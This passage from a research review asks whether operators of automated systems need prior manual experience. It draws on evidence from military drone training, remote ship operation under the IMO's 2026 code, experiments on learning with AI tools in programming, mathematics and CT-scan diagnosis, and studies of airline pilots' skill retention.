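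One graduate's experience is weak evidence, but the problem is not new. Most of the regional airlines that Casner surveyed for the classroom study said that significant numbers of new pilots failed initial training because of difficulties with automation. Soo and Mavin followed ten trainees at two regional airlines for five months and found that the trainees refined their use of automation late, during everyday flights. Earlier teaching might help, as long as it includes practice. The trainees had already taken classroom lessons, which didn't fully transfer to the simulator or the aircraft.

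The AIN writer also thinks that training aircraft can be too modern. Many airliners still have older flight computers with clumsy keypads, which a student used to the latest screens may never have seen. This is a reason to practise on the equipment the airline uses, whether or not the student has learned to fly by hand.

Some writers would delay advanced equipment. Plane & Pilot's *In Praise Of Analog Gauges* advises most students to start with round dials and add new features step by step, but says future airline pilots may do better starting on glass cockpits. A contributor to Aerospace America puts much of the blame for modern pilots' errors on the idea that people should train in the aircraft they will eventually fly, and contrasts those pilots with the airmail pilots of the 1920s, who flew without electronics. This is a poor comparison because early airmail flying was notoriously dangerous.

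Students can learn to use the autopilot early without giving up many hours of manual flying. The AIN writer suggests that schools set up a desktop simulator of an airliner's systems, with a proper syllabus, for less than $2,500. Casner's results suggest this is sensible for students who are also learning to fly by hand, but nobody has tested it on students who aren't.

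## Must operators of drones and remote ships first fly or sail?

Airlines don't hire pilots who have never flown by hand, but armed forces have let people without that experience operate drones since at least the 1990s. Shipping companies now face a similar choice over ships controlled from shore. In both jobs, the dispute about manual experience is also about whom to hire.

An employer who insists on qualified pilots or ship's officers gets people who can handle the vehicle, know the traffic and weather around it, and have had to judge risks for themselves. These people have also passed a demanding selection process, so they might have made good operators even if they had never flown or sailed.

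### Air Force pilots and Army soldiers

Weeks (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, compared the entry rules for several military drones. Three of them show how far the rules differed in about 1999:

| Drone | Who could operate it | Controls | Training on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force Predator | Officers who were pilots, or navigators with a commercial pilot's licence and an instrument rating | Joystick, throttle and pedals, with an autopilot for part of the flight | 9 weeks |
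| US Army Hunter | Enlisted soldiers, no flying experience needed | Mostly autopilot, but a second operator took off and landed by hand | 23 weeks, plus 16 for the second operator |
| British Army Phoenix | Artillery soldiers, no flying experience needed | A menu of commands, no joystick | 3 weeks |

The nine weeks of Predator training were in addition to about a year of basic pilot training and a further course on a crewed aircraft. A Hunter operator who also learned to land needed 39 weeks in total.

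The Army still needed manual skill from some of its operators. The Hunter's "external pilot" stood outside the control station and landed the drone with sticks like those of a radio-controlled model aeroplane. Before training for this job, candidates had to do well at supervising the drone or operating its camera, and the Army tried them out on a model aeroplane. They therefore learned to fly by hand after working with the automation, the reverse of manual-first training. Weeks reports that enlisted operators served successfully, but gives no figures comparing them with pilots.

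The Air Force's rule required pilots when the service was already 855 short. Weeks attributed the rule mainly to airspace requirements. In March 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to treat drones outside restricted airspace as aircraft. The Predator could fly at 25,000 feet, where its operator needed an instrument rating. The Hunter flew lower and closer to its operator, so it could stay in restricted airspace, where operators didn't need the rating.

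This can't have been the original reason, since the Air Force's rule already appeared in a course syllabus from February 1998. The reason also justifies requiring only an instrument rating, which a civilian can earn, not a military pilot's whole training.

More automated drones didn't always have looser entry rules. The Global Hawk, a large drone then in development, normally followed a programmed flight plan, and its controllers intervened by choosing commands such as "return to base". They still wanted recruits to have an instrument rating and more than 500 flying hours. They told Weeks that flying had taught them to imagine themselves inside the aircraft, which helped them notice when something was wrong and decide whether to override the plan.

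That claim is about failure detection and judgement, not handling skill. It may be right, but people who have all flown can't easily tell which of their abilities came from flying. The Phoenix had a similar set of commands and a three-week course, though it flew only about 38 nautical miles from its operators and mistakes probably mattered less.

### How much flying is enough?

The Air Force asked its research laboratory whether Predator operators needed to have flown crewed aircraft. Schreiber, Lyon, Martin and Confer published an answer in 2002. According to Triplett's *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing* (2008), they tested non-pilots, civilian private pilots, civilian instrument pilots, graduates of military training on the T-1 and the T-38, pilots selected for the Predator but new to it, and experienced Predator pilots.

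All seven groups did three kinds of task in a simulator. Ball, Gluck and colleagues describe the laboratory's tasks in *Comparing Three Variants of a Computational Process Model of Basic Aircraft Maneuvering*. The first was to change speed, height or heading at a precise, steady rate. (Two of the manoeuvres that Blitch's students later practised were of this kind.) The second was a standard approach and landing, and the third was to film a target on the ground through a small gap in the clouds.

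Williams (2007), in *Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements*, reports that the non-pilots did significantly worse than everyone else and the experienced Predator pilots significantly better. The groups in between performed at about the same level. Triplett adds that the pilots selected for the Predator had hundreds more flying hours than the T-38 graduates and the civilian instrument pilots, but were not significantly better. As little as 150 to 200 hours of recent flying seemed to be enough.

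Ball and colleagues suggest that those hours teach pilots to set pitch and engine speed to known values and then make small corrections. A pitch of 3 degrees and an engine speed of 4,300 revolutions per minute, for example, will keep a Predator level at 67 knots. A novice who doesn't know these values adjusts by watching the speed and height, which respond late, and so tends to overcorrect, as inexperienced plant operators do. Experience in another aircraft teaches the method but not the Predator's values, which would explain why some flying helped a lot, more flying added little, and time on the Predator itself helped most.

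The study is good evidence against requiring a long career in crewed aircraft for this kind of handling, but weaker evidence that 150 hours are necessary. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, so the pilots may already have had more aptitude than the non-pilots. They also didn't vary the hours to find a threshold, or give non-pilots 150 hours in a Predator simulator instead. Williams points out that we therefore don't know whether simulator training would transfer as well as flying. The study also covered only stick-and-rudder skills, not communication or airspace management.

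An older experiment suggests that better controls can replace some handling skill. Williams reports that Fogel and colleagues (1973) had Navy attack pilots, model-aircraft hobbyists and people with neither background fly a simulated drone by joystick. The Navy pilots scored best, but the other two groups improved significantly with practice. All three groups flew better when the stick commanded the drone's bank and pitch than when it moved the control surfaces directly. Fogel and colleagues thought a short simulator course could bring many relatively untrained people up to standard if they met some minimum selection criteria.

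Some flying habits may even hinder a drone operator, who has to land without cues from balance or peripheral vision. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports evidence that experienced pilots may need to unlearn their reliance on both, especially when landing.

Video-game players are another possible source of recruits, because they are used to controlling things on a screen. Triplett interviewed nine people to compare the skills of pilots, drone pilots and gamers, and concluded that frequent gamers can reliably learn and retain new skills, many of them relevant to the Predator. But nobody in the study flew anything, so it shows only where people think the skills overlap. To find out whether gaming can replace even the first few hours of flying, researchers would need to test gamers on the same simulator tasks as the other groups.

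### Do pilots handle drone failures better?

Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, tested how people respond when a drone fails. Sixteen pilots with 73 to 3,000 flying hours and sixteen people who had never flown each supervised a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. In the automatic condition, the drone followed a programmed route. In the "manual" condition, participants clicked buttons to change its heading and altitude, so nobody used a joystick. The engine or the heading control failed four times. Each time, a number on the screen turned red, and participants only had to press the right recovery button.

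Sound had a significant effect on responses to engine failures, but flying experience and the level of automation did not. A quarter of the people who heard neither an alarm nor engine noise failed to respond within five seconds, while everyone with sound responded in time.

The result for experience is less informative than it looks. A quarter of the sixteen was only four people, and under the test Williams used, the effect of experience could have been statistically significant only if all four had belonged to the same group. The task was also much easier than handling a real failure, because the display marked the faulty system and one button fixed it. It would not have shown any advantage pilots have in diagnosing an unmarked fault.

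Pilots stayed significantly closer to the route than non-pilots in the manual condition. Williams had not expected this, and could not say whether flight training was the reason or whether people who become pilots differ in other ways, such as personality. The pilots were also about five years older on average, and twelve of them were men, compared with seven of the non-pilots.

Accident records cover real failures, but they are even harder to interpret. Aviation Today describes an Air Force study in which experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted operators with no military flight training. If flying teaches people to judge risk, the pilots should have made fewer. But given the entry rules at the time, probably most of the pilots flew Predators and the enlisted operators flew Hunters and other smaller drones. A Predator pilot landed from inside a control station,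 whereas a Hunter's external pilot could see the aircraft. The Predator could also stay up for 24 hours, more than twice as long as the Hunter. A fair comparison of the operators would need at least the number of flights and landings on each drone.

Operators' flying experience can also affect which causes of accidents get recorded. Tvaryanas and colleagues, whose 2005 accident study Williams cites, found that 26.5% of Predator accidents involved problems with instruments or sensory feedback, while such problems were less apparent in accidents with other drones. The researchers speculated that Air Force operators, being used to real cockpits, were more likely to notice what the control station left out. In that case, hiring pilots would change the recorded causes of accidents without necessarily changing the number of accidents.

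### Training drone pilots from the start

The Air Force eventually relaxed its rule because it needed more drone pilots. It had planned a six-month course for people without flying experience, but dropped the plan in January 2007, according to Triplett. In September 2008 General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, warned of a shortage. He ordered the Air Force to send 100 new pilot-school graduates a year straight to drones and to run a trial to see whether people with no pilot training could learn to fly them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*.

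Shephard Media's *First group of UPT pilots graduate from Predator training* reports that the first graduates sent straight to the Predator took a course of 84 classroom hours, 16 simulator hours and 8 flight hours. An instructor thought their greatest strength was their ability and willingness to learn. Experienced pilots were not always as willing. Triplett quotes a former attack pilot who commanded a Predator squadron and admitted to being less motivated to work with a drone after growing up wanting to fly.

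For the trial, the Air Force chose 20 captains from more than 70 volunteers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They first took the same light-aircraft screening course as ordinary pilot candidates, which lasted 25 hours, according to Triplett. Eight of the first group passed, matching the usual pass rate. In 2009 the Air Force set up a separate drone career and a course for officers who had never flown.

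The new route therefore still included manual flying, but less of it, much as the multi-crew licence does for student airline pilots. The screening gave beginners a little experience of flying and removed those who coped badly with it. If its graduates later did well, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the 25 hours of practice and how much to the selection.

Some in the Air Force doubted that the short route was enough. In 2014 a Predator training squadron found that its students from the new drone-only course needed more check rides, or flight tests, than those from traditional pilot training, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014). Major Jack Antedomenico, who worked at the base where students learned to launch and land the drones, called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation".

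The extra check rides suggest that these students found the course harder, which fits the gap between pilots and non-pilots in the laboratory. But the traditional students had already spent far longer flying and been through a much longer selection process. Triplett cites a figure of 140 flight hours and eight demanding check rides for military pilot training. A private licence requires much less than a military pilot's wings, and a few extra check rides may be worthwhile if they avoid a year of pilot training.

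Handling skill is the part of a pilot's background that the armed forces have replaced most successfully. They used automation for the Phoenix and a specialist to land the Hunter. It is less clear how well they have replaced knowledge of the airspace. Williams noted in 2007 that people with no experience in crewed aircraft were successfully flying the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones, but thought their inexperience might matter once the drones flew in airspace populated by other aircraft. Marine officers gave Weeks a similar reason for having an aviator command each mission, even though the person flying the drone could be an enlisted marine straight out of basic training.

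### Ships supervised from shore

There is much less evidence on remote shipping. Few ships sail without a crew, although a growing number of trials have succeeded, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Most researchers have therefore asked experts what remote operators will need.

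*Technology and training*, a thesis on how deck officers might move to remote operation, concludes that operators will need seafaring experience, situational awareness and safety awareness. It draws on specialist interviews and a questionnaire in which deck officers expressed mixed opinions about remote and autonomous shipping. Deck officers know the work at sea best, but they also have a stake in whether employers keep requiring their qualifications.

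The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) instead started with what the new job would require. It expected operators to become supervisors of the ship's systems, and so to need different competences. In EMSA's study, *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) worked out what operators would have to do on three kinds of voyage: a one-hour ferry crossing, a short trip by a small container ship and a long one by a bulk carrier. With help from more than 40 experts, they described 38 processes and the competences each required, and turned these into a curriculum. According to EMSA's summary, the processes range from planning a voyage to dealing with malfunctions and emergencies.

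A list like this makes it easier to see which parts of seagoing experience an operator would use. A ferry operator might need to take over near a quay within seconds, whereas somebody watching a bulk carrier in mid-ocean may have time to ask an experienced captain for advice. But a list of competences doesn't show how people best acquire them. An operator could learn to recognise when a ship is rolling dangerously, for example, through a year at sea, a month in a simulator or some other training.

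Time at sea also doesn't prepare operators for every part of the new job. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe says that one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean crossings, while a ship's officer looks after only one. Porathe also expects operators who seldom have to intervene to lose their skills and their "ship sense". An employer who hires former officers for their ship sense may therefore need to give them regular practice.

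Targeted training for remote operators does exist. DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships, has published a competence standard for them and offers certificates based on it. SWZ|Maritime reports that the standard covers emergencies, communication on the ship's behalf and use of the control room's equipment. A certificate can show that somebody has met this standard, which may not cover everything an officer learns at sea.

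The maritime studies are useful for designing courses, but they can't show whether operators need to have sailed. Expert opinion is weak evidence on that point, as it was for the Global Hawk. A stronger test would put equally trained officers and newcomers through the same unannounced failures. A third group with a few months at sea would also be useful, since the Predator study suggests that early experience may bring most of the benefit.

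### What the maritime rules say

The IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would apply from 2032.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships describes a supervisor's job. Remote crew should be able to interpret what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions and override it if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The master remains responsible for the ship even from shore. If anyone is on board, however, the master should be too, according to The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*.

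Under the MASS Code, national authorities decide whether operators of remote ships must have sailed. The international rules on seafarers' training (STCW) require future deck officers to spend time at sea. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that a country's maritime authority "may" consider those standards for people in a remote control centre. One country could therefore require qualified officers while another accepts people who have never worked on a ship.

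The STCW rules may also change. An IMO subcommittee made progress on a comprehensive review of them in February 2026 but did not finish it, according to BIMCO's *HTW 12* (2026). gCaptain expects the traditional path to becoming an officer to survive, and officers to spend more of their time managing autonomous systems.

The IMO's safety committee is due to restart a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase", whose results will help shape the mandatory code. If countries choose different entry rules in the meantime, their records could help show how much time at sea matters. The records would need to cover uneventful voyages as well as accidents, and include each operator's background, the type of ship, the route, the level of automation and the hours supervised. Without those details, comparisons of officers with newcomers in 2030 will have the same problem as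 the earlier comparisons of Predator pilots with Army operators.

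## Do beginners who learn with AI tools learn to check them?

Many junior programmers now learn to program with a tool that can write code for them, and some medical trainees learn to read scans with software that marks suspicious spots. Like drone operators who have never flown a plane, they may end up supervising work they have never done unaided. The tools make mistakes, and earlier generations learned to recognise mistakes largely from the ones they made themselves.

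An AI agent is a program that carries out many steps by itself. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the person supervising one has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. This is much like detecting and diagnosing failures in a control room, but with far more to read. The three authors argue that people who use agents for work they have never learned may never acquire the knowledge they need to oversee that work. Their position paper reports no experiment, so the argument depends on studies of how people learn with AI.

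Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work during training. Skill decay is the loss of a skill already learned. Gan and Gan (2026) discuss a possible example of decay in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the fall in doctors' unaided detection rates after AI was introduced in colonoscopy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the term never-skilling and with "mis-skilling", which means learning an AI's errors as if they were correct.

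Never-skilling is harder to detect than skill decay. An employer can compare an experienced doctor's unaided work with the same doctor's earlier results, but a beginner who has always used AI has no earlier results. Finding out what the beginner has missed requires comparing them with people who learned differently.

### Learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports such a comparison with 52 programmers. All regularly used Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had coded for at least seven years, so they were beginners only at Trio.

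Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Both groups received written instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

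Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered reading code, debugging (finding and explaining errors), and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily look up the syntax.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.74, p = .01) and finished about two minutes sooner, though the time difference was not significant. The published percentages for the score gap don't quite agree, but the gap is large by any of them. The paper reports 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. But 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%, which fits the 65% that a chart in the same summary shows for the group without AI.

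The gap in quiz scores was widest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's code, and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to debug by running into more errors, a median of three each compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors were simple typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as giving it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself, and programmers had to learn something about how Trio works to fix them.

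This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to analyse the types of question separately, and the quiz had only 14 questions across three types. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the tasks, and the gap might shrink or grow over months of using the library.

The flat $150 payment and the instruction to work as fast as possible may have made the AI group's results worse than they would be in a job. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would use it again the next day. However, many junior programmers also have deadlines.

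### How the programmers used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

| What they asked the assistant to do | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Write code and explain it in the same request | 3 | 24 | 68% |
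| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer a question or two, then write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts wrote their own code and fixed their own errors. They scored about as well as the group without AI, so the AI's explanations did not stop them from learning. Five others had the AI write code, asked about what it had written, and also did well. If that result is reliable, learners may not need to produce the work by hand, as long as they try to understand it.

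Another comparison supports this idea. People who typed out the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it in, but they scored no better on the quiz.

However, the groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The four who kept asking it to debug were also the slowest, so they may have been struggling from the start. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. Researchers would have to assign people to ask for explanations to find out whether doing so protects learning.

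### Tutors that give hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study in school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers.

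Students with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who practised without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. These percentages are relative, so if the students who practised without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the test, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the group without AI but did no better than that group on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

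The guarded tutor therefore removed most of the harm but had no clear benefit. As in the simulated juice plant, practice scores poorly predicted what people could do alone.

Further trials found a similar loss. Liu and colleagues tested 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI help improved their immediate results but harmed their later unaided work (d ≈ −0.42), mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that they also became less persistent. That could matter to a supervisor, who often has to try several wrong explanations when tracing an unfamiliar fault.

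### When AI help improved unaided work

Other experiments found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and most of those chose ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference was not significant (p = .068).

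Incentives may partly explain the contrast with the Trio experiment. The undergraduates earned a lottery ticket for every correct test answer, and few finished early. More than half of the students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain concepts. Students with access also spent more of their time reading and searching, and less writing.

The few students who mostly had ChatGPT write for them, probably six or seven, submitted much better essays than the group without AI. When they wrote unaided a week later, they no longer had an advantage. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards using AI for help rather than for answers, and test scores rose in four of them. Those experiments are better evidence than the differences among Contractor and Reyes's own students, who chose how to use the tool.

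In a pooled analysis of 14 other studies, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so it would be wrong to conclude that AI usually stops people from learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Learners who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. The writing experiment in *Coach not crutch* also favoured AI.

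Beginners may benefit less from AI tools than people who already know the work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This result favours learning the trade before using AI. But senior lawyers differ from junior ones in other ways besides training, such as perhaps being better at choosing which suggestions to study.

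### Medical trainees

Writers on medical training often recommend starting without AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they reach basic competence. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, warns that trainees who rely on AI to point out subtle changes in the gut may never learn to see them unaided. It also mentions evidence that AI can narrow the area endoscopists look at. *Upskilling or deskilling?*, a 2025 study of radiology residents, raises the concern that newcomers who learn alongside AI may be unprepared for the wider range of cases in real practice.

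The largest recent experiment with novices gives little support to these fears, though they are reasonable. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two studies, 336 trainees heard an hour's lecture and then watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI's output: an outline around the suspicious nodule, the probability of cancer and seven measurements. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, again with or without AI.

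| AI in the workshop | AI while judging scans | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

The workshop with AI slightly improved later unaided diagnosis (p = .034), the opposite of never-skilling. In the second study, 80 trainees had AI for their first 15 scans but not for the next 15. They got 87.7% of the second set right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked unaided throughout.

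This result may differ from the programming result partly because the scan stayed on the screen beside the AI's verdict. Trainees could compare the two and still had to make a diagnosis, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without reading it. He and colleagues also offered prizes for the best performers.

The comparison may have favoured the AI group, because the unaided trainees apparently got no feedback on their first 15 scans, while the AI, which was right five times out of six, gave the other group a rough answer key. A fairer comparison group would have diagnosed the same scans by hand and then seen the confirmed results, as trainees normally would in a manual course. That group might have done as well as the AI group.

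### Catching the AI's errors

The CT experiment also recorded what trainees did when the AI was wrong, which few studies of learning do. The AI misjudged five of the 30 scans. Trainees who had first seen it in the workshop were no more likely to reject its wrong verdicts (65.5% of the time) than those who first saw it while judging the scans (66.7%, p = .72).

The AI workshop did make trainees more willing to accept the AI's correct verdicts. They rejected correct verdicts 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for trainees without the workshop, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between 75.5% and 81.3% in the table. Even the best group did slightly worse than the AI alone, which got 83.3% right.

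He and colleagues report a second analysis in which the trainees from the AI workshop did seem better at rejecting the AI's errors (81.2% versus 70.5%). This analysis counts the AI as diagnosing cancer only when it gave a probability of at least 95%. Judging by the published statistics, this raises the number of "wrong" verdicts from five to thirteen, and the extra eight must be cancers that the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw a figure of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as having overruled the AI, despite agreeing with it. The first analysis is therefore the better test of whether trainees caught the AI's mistakes.

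Trainees who had the AI only while judging scans found 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for trainees with no AI, but they were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms. Trainees who had the AI throughout found about 83%. Some practice with the tool seems to help people use it without missing more cancers, as supporters of automation-only training would expect.

### Trials that vary the order

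Very few trials give one group AI from the start and another group AI only after a period of unaided work, then test both on the same AI errors.

The CT experiment, shown in the last two rows of the table, comes closest. Both groups ended by judging scans with AI, but only one had first been introduced to the work without it. The group that had AI from the start was more accurate and no worse at catching errors. But both groups watched a video during the workshop instead of practising diagnosis. Their training differed for only 25 minutes, far less than a year of reading scans by hand, and there were only five AI errors, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in how well the groups caught them.

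Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-discussed experiment on essay writing, did switch people between working with AI and working without it. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT.

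ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. When they later wrote unaided, they still seemed less engaged. But only 18 people took part in the final session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). If nine switched in each direction, an ordinary comparison between the two groups would reach significance only with a difference of at least about one standard deviation. It would probably miss a real but moderate effect, and any significant difference it found would probably be an overestimate.

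The main problem with the swap is that the two groups did different things in the final session, which more participants would not have fixed. Someone writing with ChatGPT may show different brain activity from someone writing alone, whatever either of them did before. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, so comparing them with people who had already done so three times would be unfair. Brain activity also doesn't measure whether someone can spot a false claim in an essay.

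Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the study but criticise its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. Kosmyna also told Scientific American that the study couldn't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The session in which participants swapped conditions is a reason to run a larger trial, but it provides almost no evidence about which order is better.

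### Producing work and judging it

Gan and Gan distinguish producing a first version of work from judging whether it is correct and fit for use. Nearly all the experiments on learning with AI test whether people can later produce something unaided, such as a solved equation or an essay. Skill at producing work probably helps people judge it, but someone can produce work well and still judge it poorly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when checking code, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that the code was correct because it had passed its automated tests.

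*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports one of the few experiments in which people practised judging. The experiment randomly assigned 552 US adults to check ten health claims with the AI's answer first, with the evidence first, or by working with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims from evidence alone.

People who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and possibly slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = .052). If the answer-first group had judged 70% of cases correctly, this ratio would put the evidence-first group at about 65%. The result counts against the idea that people learn to judge better by looking at the evidence before the AI's answer. However, the experiment had no group without practice, so it can't show whether either group learned anything. The AI's answers were also always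 correct, so nobody practised catching its errors.

The trial with patent lawyers may provide better evidence. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration for the same trial, describes junior and expert lawyers writing sections of patents and critiquing existing drafts, with and without AI, then repeating the tasks after three months. If the juniors' critiques improved but their unaided drafting did not, beginners could be learning to check work that they can't yet produce. The opposite result would strengthen the case for manual practice.

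The tools in these experiments were also much less capable than current ones. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the programmers and the American undergraduates used GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Programmers now often use models as agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding, because some participants in their experiment had to think hard about the task to write a good question.

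People don't necessarily learn less from better models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review pooling earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, though the versions it discusses are as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A more capable model can explain things more accurately, which should help people who ask it to. But it also makes fewer mistakes, so a beginner gets less practice at noticing them.

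## How long does manual skill last once automation takes over?

A pilot who learned to fly by hand at 20 may not need that skill in an emergency until 45, after years of mostly supervising an autopilot. The early training helps in that emergency only if enough of the skill is left. Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade with disuse. Studies of pilots suggest that some parts of the skill last much longer than others, and that recent practice makes a large difference.

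### What airline pilots keep and lose

To measure forgetting properly, researchers have to test people twice, with a break from practice in between. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises one such study of instrument flying, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971). After four months without flying, pilots who had learned well could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

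Airline pilots rarely go months without flying, but they stop doing the parts of the job that automation does for them. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had practised a lot of flying by hand during their first training, without an autopilot or the steering cues of a flight director. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

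The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. While descending towards the airport by hand, they left their assigned course only once in 96 attempts. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10 of 96 attempts by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. They could still tune the radio beacons, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway, most by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed all the navigation tasks without a mistake.

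The experimenters also switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
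| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they had difficulty finding the cause and keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime. The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

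Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills survive prolonged use of automation reasonably well, while cognitive skills are prone to forgetting. Their own figures don't divide quite so neatly. When pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away by hand, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual conditions. That is 38%, the same as the share who flew the wrong heading. (The paper's table puts these errors in the condition without a flight director, but its text says the opposite.)

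Nobody had tested these pilots at the start of their careers, so some may never have learned the weaker skills well. Three of the 16 did not report much early training with puzzling instrument readings. But Mengelkoch's before-and-after tests make forgetting the more likely explanation, as does a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues. According to Gan and Gan, that review found that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones.

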